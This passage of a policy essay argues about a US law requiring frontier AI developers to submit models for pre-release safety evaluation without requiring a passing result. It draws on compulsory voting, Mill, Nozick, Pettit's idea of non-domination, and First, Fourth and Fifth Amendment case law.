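Some developers have asked for a law. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI's September request included evaluation before deployment. Similarly, most Australians support the law that compels them to vote.

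Universal turnout does not benefit every voter, because elections have losers. Compulsory voting in Australia helped Labor and so hurt its opponents. Developers could all benefit if evaluations prevented failures that would damage trust in the whole industry, although a company that expected to beat its competitors by taking less care would still be worse off under the rule.

### Why each developer matters more than each voter

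One absence also matters more in a small group. An election's result will almost certainly be the same if one of 150 million voters stays home, but if one of five frontier developers skips evaluation, the dangerous model may go untested. Brennan's lottery could replace a full election because a random sample of voters resembles the rest, but evaluators would learn little about one company's models by testing those of the other four.

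The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "particularity problem" for the objection that voting is only one way of serving the public. The objection applies less to developers, because only they can give evaluators access to an unreleased model. It does give Congress a reason to consider accepting evaluations from several qualified bodies rather than only from CAISI.

Because there are so few developers, they can also influence the test. OpenAI, for example, wants CAISI to develop some of its methods with them. Evaluators may need the developers' expertise, but this is a little like letting the largest parties draw the electoral districts. Voters have no comparable power over how officials count their ballots, so evaluation law needs protections against conflicts of interest that a compulsory voting law does not.

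### Which arguments carry over

| Argument for compulsory voting | Does it apply to developers? |
|---|---|
| It solves a collective action problem | Yes, and more strongly when rivals gain by skipping evaluation |
| People who stay away free-ride on the rest | Partly, since an untested developer benefits from public trust that others earned |
| It makes political influence more equal | No |
| It encourages people to see themselves as citizens | No |
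| The burden is slight | Much less clearly, because a delay can cost millions |
| People keep a free choice | Only about release, and under deliberate pressure |

Arguments for compulsory voting that appeal to equality and citizenship do not apply to AI developers, because they concern what democracies owe to persons. Some objections to compulsory voting do not apply for the same reason. A citizen may stay home because she rejects the state's authority over her, and the right to abstain that Lever defends protects that choice. A company's liberty may have moral weight, but a company has no vote to withhold, so this right does not apply to it.

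The voting analogy answers one objection to requiring developers to submit models for evaluation without requiring a particular result, which is that it makes no sense to compel one without the other. Australia has required its citizens to vote for a century without telling them whom to vote for. But the stronger reasons for making developers take part are the danger to people outside the company and the pressure of competition, and neither depends on the analogy.

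## Liberty objections in political philosophy

A law that requires people to take part but leaves the result to them may make sense and still violate their liberty. Whether it does depends partly on what freedom is. If freedom is non-interference, people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct or coerce them. A submission-only rule reduces this freedom because it stops a developer from releasing a model on the day it chooses. If freedom is non-domination, people are unfree when someone holds unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A submission-only rule might reduce or increase this kind of freedom, depending on whose power it checks.

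### Coercing a company that has harmed nobody

Mandatory evaluation would hold back a developer's new model even if the developer had done nothing wrong. The classic basis for objecting to this is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may restrain people only to protect others from harm. Mill thought governments were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crimes than the power to punish them, because almost anything people may legitimately do could also make some crime easier. For example, an AI model that helps a student understand a virus could also help a criminal. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes a shift toward "preventing harm before it occurs," the kind of policy that worried Mill.

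Mill thought the state may act before anyone gets hurt. He wrote that a "probability of damage" to others can justify interference, though it does not always do so, and he used the sale of poisons to work out how far the state may go. He thought a ban would be right if people used poisons only for murder, but since poisons also have useful purposes, a ban would hurt innocent buyers. He accepted compulsory warning labels, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

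Mill preferred a register of poison sales. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would not stop an honest buyer, but they would make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection. Mill borrowed Jeremy Bentham's term "preappointed evidence" for records that the law requires people to create in case of a later dispute.

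A rule that requires developers to submit a model for evaluation, but not to pass, resembles the measures Mill accepted. The published findings work like a label, and the evaluator's file is preappointed evidence, recorded in advance for any later lawsuit. Licensing is closer to the doctor's certificate, which he rejected. But a label costs almost nothing and delays nobody, whereas an evaluation may keep a useful model from everyone for a month. Mill judged these measures by the burden on people with legitimate uses, so by his standard a slow enough evaluation would be as bad as the certificate.

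Mill's reason for preferring warnings to force is also weaker for AI. He imagined a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is sure to collapse and there is no time for a warning, an officer may pull the person back, since the person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer may only give a warning, because only the person crossing can judge whether the risk to himself is worth taking. A developer that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk, so it does not have the same claim to be the only judge. Mill's distrust of preventive laws is still a good reason to confine evaluations to a few severe dangers.

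The American philosopher Robert Nozick had a stricter view of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought a legitimate state could do no more than protect the rights of life, liberty, property and contract. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he admitted that merely risky acts are a serious problem for such a theory. If an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm (the probability of the harm times its size) exceeds some limit, that limit must be below a penny, because the natural rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Driving to work would then violate a stranger's rights if it carried a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking their $10,000 car, an expected loss of one cent.

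Nozick found no principled limit, but he suggested that people may sometimes forbid a risky act if they compensate those who have to give it up. His example was a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Any one of them might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance which of them would, and Nozick thought it unfair to make them bear the whole burden of that uncertainty. The people who gain safety should therefore compensate them for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis.

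A developer with a safe model could make a similar claim, since it has to wait only because nobody can yet tell its model from a dangerous one. But Nozick limited the principle to important activities that almost everyone takes part in. He thought that neighbors who stop a manufacturer from using an unusually dangerous process owe him no compensation, even if that process was his most profitable option. Training a frontier model is much more like using that process than like driving a car, and the rule delays the release rather than forbidding it. The public might still choose to pay for the tests, but Nozick's principle does not require it.

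*Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz 1978) argued that Nozick's solution was radically mistaken and that the mistake showed the limits of reasoning from a society without a state. That criticism does not help developers much, because even Nozick, one of the strongest philosophical defenders of property rights, did not think people could impose whatever risks they liked until somebody got hurt.

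### Taking staff time, computers and secrets

Nozick also compared taxes on earnings to forced labor, since taking the pay for some of a person's hours is like making him work those hours for someone else. A duty to support an evaluation looks even more like forced labor, because the state demands the work itself. If 20 engineers spend four 40-hour weeks helping the testers, the company gives up 3,200 hours of skilled work. It also has to supply computing power it could have sold and show outsiders its most valuable secrets.

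The law does not force any engineer to work, however. The company pays its staff as usual, they can quit, and the company can avoid the duty by not releasing a frontier model. The duty mostly costs the company money, so the dispute is largely about who should pay to find out how dangerous a product is. Lever warns against justifying one compulsory duty by pointing to others, because each needs its own grounds. For example, people owe taxes partly according to their ability to pay, and they owe jury service to defendants. Developers owe an evaluation because they create the risk and expect to profit from it.

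Nozick argued that flights should continue if they are worth more than the cost of their noise to people living nearby, but he thought it fairest for airports, airlines and ultimately passengers to bear that cost. By the same logic, developers should pay for evaluations and pass the cost on to their customers.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* revives a 1938 complaint by Garet Garrett, a critic of the New Deal, about government taking "the ultimate power of initiative" from private enterprise. A rule that only requires developers to submit their models for evaluation leaves them most of that power, because they still decide what to build, how to train it and whether to release it.

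The risk of losing trade secrets is a more serious objection. A developer can estimate what a month's delay and 3,200 hours of work will cost, and the public could repay it. But a trade secret is valuable only while rivals do not know it. If an evaluator lets a copy of the weights leak, nobody can undo the leak, and fair compensation might be more than the evaluator could pay. A statute should therefore let evaluators work on the developer's premises where possible, punish leaks, and make the government liable for leaks by its own staff.

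Protection for secrets can also go too far. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact their public transparency reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan considers these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything," and would have developers file the unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator. Someone other than the developer would settle disputes over redactions. This would protect developers' methods without letting them hide evidence that their models are dangerous.

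### Evaluators' power and developers' power

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of freedom as non-domination, traces the idea to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that a free Roman could ideally make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever other people wished. A slave lacked this protection even if a kind master let him live almost as he pleased. His latitude would last only as long as the master's kindness, so he would always have to keep the master happy.

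Evaluators might hold a similar power over developers, even without a veto. An official could leak an unflattering draft just before a share sale, keep asking for more documents, or mention that another agency was considering an investigation of the developer. Developers would have a reason to please officials even if no official ever did these things.

Events in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. The Miami Herald reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who objected to hanging a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head." Damocles could not enjoy his banquet because a sword hung above him by a hair, although it never fell, and Pettit would likewise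 object to power that nobody has yet used.

Much of the complaint was about power without rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the export control directive "arbitrary power." It argued that like cases call for like treatment, so the administration should have been sending letters to other labs too. A month later its analyst Juan Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, suggested that the informal approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI," a formal approval agency like the one for drugs. This is a striking suggestion from a libertarian, but it makes sense if freedom is non-domination, because a company can plan around a strict law but can only try to stay on good terms with an official who can decide as he likes.

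None of this counts against compulsory evaluation itself, because officials acted without an evaluation statute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that the lack of a legislative framework leaves companies exposed to "the volatility of policymakers." On Pettit's view, interference is domination only if those subject to it cannot control or contest it. A statute could specify what evaluators may ask for, when they must finish and how a developer can challenge them. Such a statute would interfere with developers but might leave them less dominated than they were in June.

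Pettit also holds that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom only if it is not subject to that person's will. A developer that promises to wait for test results, but can withdraw the promise, is therefore as free as before. Because the developer can withdraw it, the promise gives the public very little security.

A few executives decide whether to release models that could harm people who have never used them, which puts the public in a position in some ways like that of a slave with a kind master. Just Security makes this argument about the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to reduce cybersecurity risks without specifying by how much. Anthropic's choices seemed reasonable, but the next company's might not be, and democratic societies should not have to "depend on the moral restraint of corporate leaders." *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary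 and unaccountable power. The argument is stronger for outsiders than for users, because users can often switch to another product, but a hospital can't avoid an attack by a criminal using somebody else's model that way.

A submission-only rule partly solves this problem. The developer can still release a dangerous model, but it must publish what the evaluators found and defend its decision, which helps people contest that decision in court, in the market or in Congress. Someone who took non-domination seriously would prefer this rule to voluntary testing, but would probably prefer to let officials block releases, subject to review by a judge. Non-domination therefore supports drafting the statute carefully far better than it supports leaving developers alone.

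### The freedom to compute and publish

Advocates of permissionless innovation think people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and governments should deal with harms as they appear. Thierer, one of the best-known advocates, describes markets as a discovery process in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On this view, competition shows which ideas work, and officials cannot know this in advance, so a rule that slows every new model also slows what people learn from it.

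Thierer's main target in that essay is government ownership, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies. He accepts "generally applicable regulations" as one of several more sensible ways to address concerns about AI. A submission-only rule is narrower because it singles out frontier models, but it does not let officials choose which models succeed. The developer has to wait for the evaluation but does not need anyone's permission afterward.

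Waiting would do more damage if the rule applied to research. A duty that begins at public release leaves a laboratory free to train models, run experiments and publish papers. OpenAI would also let developers share a model with independent researchers and testers before or during the government's evaluation. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which counts any access by outsiders as deployment, needs a similar exception. Without one, university scientists might have to wait for the government's evaluation before looking for a model's flaws.

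Some legislators want to make computing a right. Montana's governor signed one such law, the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025), on April 16, 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). The act protects the lawful use of "computational resources," which include hardware, software and machine learning. If the state restricts this use in a way that infringes rights to property or free expression, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest that the state could not achieve by less restrictive means. Under the act, tests and permits can be restrictions. The act binds only state and local government, so it would not stop Congress from adopting a submission-only rule.

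If Montana's own officials imposed such a rule, a court would probably accept that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest and ask whether voluntary testing would be enough. But the act itself requires anyone who uses certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognized standards. According to the bill's amended title, an earlier version would also have required the ability to shut such systems down. Legislators dropped the shutdown requirement but kept the policy requirement, a compromise much like requiring safety evaluation without requiring a particular result.

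Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry. They cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is especially valuable, but they can do little about a bad result. Leicht explains in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Fable 5 after Anthropic showed how its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, made the model refuse them. People who download an open model can remove such safeguards. If evaluators find that an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can only release it anyway, weaken it or withhold it. A government with the power to block releases might stop many such models, so open-weight developers have more to gain than anyone from a rule that leaves the decision to them.

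They also have reason to watch who designs the rule. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organized to defend open models. OpenAI and Google signed it days after it came out, after their absence had become news, and Anthropic did not sign. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to join the frontier. Free evaluations for developers that give their models away would remove most of that cost.

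The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that many independent developers are an advantage that an authoritarian country cannot copy without losing control. But it also says that nobody can responsibly give "an unverified stranger" capabilities that would materially help make a pathogen. Developers can keep to that limit only if they know which models have those capabilities, so even a strong defender of openness has a reason to want models near the frontier tested.

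### Whose liberty a company can claim

Companies may have no liberty of their own. Mill derived the liberty of groups from that of their members. He argued that if individuals are free to run their own affairs, they are also free to agree on how to run their joint affairs, as long as these concern "no persons but themselves." Releasing a frontier model concerns many other people. Mill also thought that when a restriction on selling something violates liberty, it violates the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. On his view, a developer can object only on behalf of its shareholders, employees and users.

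Montana's law leaves room for disagreement about whether it protects companies as well as people. Its central clause refers to "citizens' fundamental rights," while the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* describes it as a guarantee for "individuals and organizations." The law can give a company rights because they are useful to people, without supposing that the company has the same moral claim to them as a person. This is so even though a company owns property, makes decisions and takes the blame for them, which might seem to entitle it to liberty too.

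Non-domination may not support companies' objections either. Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 challenge Pettit discusses, thinks that people who object to being in someone's power are largely objecting to being that person's inferior. If he is right, a company has little ground to object, because it was never anyone's equal. Members of the public who depend on an executive's judgment might still have grounds to object.

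A company's shareholders, employees and users have liberty claims of different strengths. Shareholders lose some profit, a risk they accepted when they invested. Employees who want to do research and publish it have a better claim, but a rule limited to public releases hardly affects them. Users may lose the most. If ten million people have to wait 30 days for a new model, they lose 300 million days of use between them. Most can use the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement, but that could matter a great deal to a scientist with a problem that only the new model can solve. Developers would therefore make a better case against long evaluations by appealing to their users' freedom than to their own.

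An individual who retrains an open model on rented computers can object that mandatory evaluation restricts his own liberty. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could treat him as a developer, but a revenue test would exempt nearly everyone in his position.

### The fear of precedent

An opponent might accept this rule but fear that once evaluators have measured something, somebody will propose a passing score. *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, noted that Amodei was proposing more power for regulators only months after the Trump administration had targeted his company. If a developer with that experience wants officials to have more power, an opponent may doubt that the rule would remain without a veto for long.

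This fear should count only to the extent that the rule makes a worse law more likely. Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of adopting licensing within ten years without a submission-only rule, and a 50% chance with one. An opponent can then count only a tenth of the harm from licensing against the rule. He should also subtract any benefit from licensing officials having already learned which tests work.

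Having no statute may not be safer for liberty. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, regards the voluntary framework as licensing in practice. Alondra Nelson, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), describes the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement." Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free expression. People who fear licensing should want Congress to limit this power, which it could do in an evaluation statute.

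Mill's discussion of alcohol suggests a better version of the objection. He thought that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differed "only in degree" from a ban, because each price increase leaves some people unable to afford it. Officials could similarly turn an evaluation into a ban by adding tests and raising fees, without changing the law. If the cost rose from $5 million to $200 million, a company with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of that revenue, while a new competitor might never reach the market. Congress could prevent this by capping the evaluation's length and cost by statute. It could also make the program expire unless renewed, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does.

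### The five questions applied to developers

The debate about compulsory voting suggested five criteria for judging such laws: how important the aim is, whether taking part serves it, how heavy the burden is, what options objectors have and whether milder alternatives exist. A submission-only rule does well on the first. Preventing an attack that could kill thousands of people is at least as important as evening out turnout, provided that evaluators keep to dangers of that kind. OpenAI's blueprint leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, an omission Khan calls defensible but also convenient for developers. The narrow scope is good for liberty, whatever the motive. But the blueprint never defines "severe risk," so evaluators could gradually add lesser dangers.

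It is less clear that taking part in evaluations serves the rule's aim, because findings prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. A statute could require a yearly count of the recommendations that developers adopted and rejected, so that Congress could judge whether the coercion was still worthwhile.

Mandatory evaluation is a much heavier burden than having to vote, but Lever's distinction between people who hold power and ordinary citizens helps justify it. She cites France, where public officials must vote in Senate elections although voting is voluntary for everyone else. Developers hold no public office, but their power over strangers is also a reason to ask more of them.

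A developer that objects to evaluation can avoid it by not releasing its model, but that is costly. Some developers might object on principle. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Pentagon criticized Anthropic for trying to limit military uses of one of its products, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that sets such limits might not want to give a model without safeguards to a government that could use it for hacking. Congress could address this objection by forbidding officials to use a submitted model for anything except evaluation, and by letting developers choose a qualified private evaluator instead of the government.

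The voluntary accord of September 2026 is the obvious milder alternative to a law. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered. If voluntary commitments led every frontier developer to publish a thorough independent evaluation before each release, a law would be hard to justify. The accord provides for audits of companies' controls, which is much less than that. Congress could still leave room for voluntary action by exempting any release for which the developer had already published an evaluation that met the statute's requirements.

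On these questions, a rule that requires only submission to evaluation is justifiable for a few large developers if the statute keeps the burden low. Five features of the statute would help with this, though each has a drawback.

| Feature | How it lightens the burden | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Spares individuals, small firms and most research | May miss a dangerous specialized model |
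| Deadlines | Limit the wait for developers and users | Evaluators may run out of time |
| Confidentiality | Protects weights and trade secrets | Can hide dangers if it extends to the findings |
| Appeal | Lets developers challenge excessive demands and mistakes | Can use up the time for testing |
| Published criteria | Limit officials' discretion and help small firms prepare | Developers may train models to pass the tests |

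Careful drafting can reduce some of these drawbacks. The law could give a judge ten days to rule on a disputed request while the rest of the evaluation continued, so that an appeal could not stall the process until time ran out. Officials could publish the dangers they test for, the access they need and how they grade results, but keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

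## Constitutional limits on compelled evaluation

Even a carefully drafted submission-only rule could fail in court. The US Constitution has no rule about compulsory testing, so judges would apply different law to each part of the duty. Requiring a developer to hand over a model or publish findings raises free speech questions, and requiring it to wait before release may do so too. An inspection can be an unlawful search, and publishing a trade secret can amount to taking property. A developer that won on only one of these points might still get part of the law struck down.

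### Handing over the model

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak, but a developer would have a weak claim that the duty to submit a model is compelled speech, because the company hands over something it has already made and expresses no opinion by doing so. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that denied their universities federal money if the schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech.

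Evaluators would also want companies to answer questions, but companies already have to report to the government on matters such as taxes and faulty medical devices. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report large price increases. Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, thought that a requirement to report to the government should face the strictest review only if it compels a political or ideological statement. She did not have to settle the point, because the Oregon law passed a fairly demanding test.

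The objection could be stronger if a statute required evaluators to measure political bias, because a developer could then argue that officials were judging its views. Tests for hacking or help with weapons are less open to that argument, but they do not avoid it completely, since a model that explains how to grow a pathogen causes harm through words.

### Facts and opinions

OpenAI's blueprint would have developers publish the findings and how they responded, which makes the speech objection much more serious. A court's ruling would depend largely on which of three tests it applied. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them as follows.

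| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws on commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | The law may survive |
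| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to the government's interest and no undue burden | The law usually survives |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could make him add that fact. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the same test to a California law that made certain pregnancy centers post an accurate notice about free or low-cost abortions, because the notice described services that the state offered rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

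Since then, judges have also counted scientific disputes as controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate, which courts struck down because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI, so a developer required to announce that its model "poses a severe risk" could make the same objection.

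In two 2024 rulings, the Ninth Circuit considered California laws that required companies to judge risks for themselves. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced them to take positions on controversial political questions. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* is closer to mandatory AI evaluation. It required online businesses to assess whether new features might harm children and to report the risks to the state. The reports were confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions on which content was harmful.

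A November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws clarified the difference between fact and opinion. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reported that the state could still make large companies disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But a divided panel blocked requirements to report emissions from suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority compared disclosures of a company's own emissions to product warnings for investors. The company did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

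The court ruled against the risk reports because they would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, so the state could still win.

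On this reasoning, Congress could probably make a developer disclose that its model completed seven of ten steps in a simulated attack, or that testers got past its safeguards in two days. Requiring the developer to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would be much riskier legally, because it would compel the kind of prediction the court rejected. But that estimate may be what the public most wants to know.

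A duty to explain how the developer responded to an evaluation is an intermediate case. *Stolfi* helps the government here. Oregon's rules required drug companies to describe the factors behind a price increase in their own words, and the majority treated those descriptions as information about a product rather than political opinion, although Judge Carlos Bea dissented. A statute could similarly require a developer to report what it changed after an evaluation and why, without making it adopt the evaluator's definition of a severe risk.

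Congress could avoid much of the problem by having CAISI publish its own findings. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money reached charities. The Court suggested that the state could collect the figures and publish them itself. But AI customers may never look at a government website, whereas San Francisco diners saw hygiene scores on Yelp while choosing a restaurant.

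Even intermediate scrutiny would require some evidence that publication does good. In the climate case, the court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, as WilmerHale notes. But the court rejected California's claim that the law would prevent misleading advertising, because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people. Congress has no comparable studies of AI evaluations. It could rely on older disclosure laws, whose results are mixed, or on better evidence from a trial period.

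A developer might also argue that findings about danger to strangers are not commercial speech, because customers learn little from them about the product. The emissions ruling suggests an answer, since investors may need to know about dangers that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. But the same court held that emissions from suppliers and customers were too remote from a company's own operations. A developer could say the same about crimes that other people might commit with its model. The government's best reply is that an evaluation measures the developer's own product, no matter who later misuses it.

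### The suit over California's training-data law

The first important test for AI disclosure concerns training data rather than safety. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, covering twelve topics. xAI sued over the law on December 29, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint about a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." The company also argued that the law compelled speech and was unconstitutionally vague.

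Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. He found nothing in the statute to support xAI's argument that the state was really trying to root out bias in training data, which would make the law an attack on the company's views. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he warned xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech claim later.

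xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, ten days after the company asked it to overturn Bernal's ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The company wants strict scrutiny. S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, joined a brief that compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks for *Zauderer* review.

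A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among those at risk, though a lawyer who filed a brief on California's side expects the state to win. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None appears to have faced a direct challenge by early December 2026. After the climate ruling, their requirements to publish risk assessments are probably easier to attack than their requirements to report incidents, which have already happened.

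### Waiting to release

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether an evaluation period counts as a prior restraint depends on whether releasing a model is speech and on how the waiting rule works.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a close precedent for mandatory evaluation. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, so his only offense was failing to submit it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law lacked procedural safeguards. The Court held that a censor who wanted to stop a film must go to court quickly and prove the case there, and that the judge must rule promptly. It did not bar states from requiring submission, which it had upheld by five votes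 to four in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* four years earlier.

Most of these safeguards would be unnecessary under a submission-only rule, because nobody can block a release. But the evaluation still needs a time limit. OpenAI's blueprint lets developers go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, which is one of its best features from a free speech standpoint. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets no deadline for finishing a test, would be harder to defend.

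Courts have given computer code some protection as speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the source code of Daniel Bernstein's encryption program was expression, and that export licensing for it lacked the procedural safeguards *Freedman* requires. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case and never replaced it. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

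Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an idea. Researchers do study weights, though. A court that followed *Corley* might give a developer that publishes its weights some First Amendment protection, yet still accept a short delay in publication aimed at dangerous abilities.

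A company that sells access through an interface publishes no weights, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A developer might have a better argument based on its users' right to receive information than on any right of its own.

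### Inspections and the chance to object

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court confirmed that officials can inspect some heavily regulated businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

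Developers would reply that frontier AI is not a closely regulated industry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but it would then be justifying warrantless inspections by citing dangers that the inspections are supposed to measure.

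*Patel* also suggests how to avoid the argument. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could spend up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It did not require a hearing every time, and officials could use an administrative subpoena, a written demand that a business can ask a judge to cancel.

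Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer would have an argument like the hotel owners' if daily fines started before a judge could consider its objection to a request for code or weights. Congress could avoid this problem by suspending fines on a disputed request until a judge had ruled. It should also require each request to be relevant and specific, since the government may not demand everything a company has, even by subpoena.

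Hiring private evaluators, as Massachusetts proposes, would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. An evaluator that used a statutory power to demand records might also count as acting for the government.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and whether disclosing the data was a taking depended on the law in force when the company submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 the government guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so disclosing data submitted in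 those years could be a taking. After 1978 companies were on notice that the agency might disclose health and safety data, so a company that submitted them anyway had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

Warning companies that their trade secrets could be published may not always make publication constitutional. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients in each brand and let officials publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The First Circuit struck down the law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The lead opinion rejected the argument that permission to keep selling cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for the companies' trade secrets.

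In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court distinguished Monsanto's case from that of raisin growers who had to give the government part of their crop. The Court reasoned that a license to sell dangerous pesticides is a valuable benefit that the government can attach conditions to, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack." Frontier developers would prefer the comparison to raisins, but a model that can help someone attack a power grid looks more like the pesticide. If a model turned out to be harmless, the government's comparison would be weaker.

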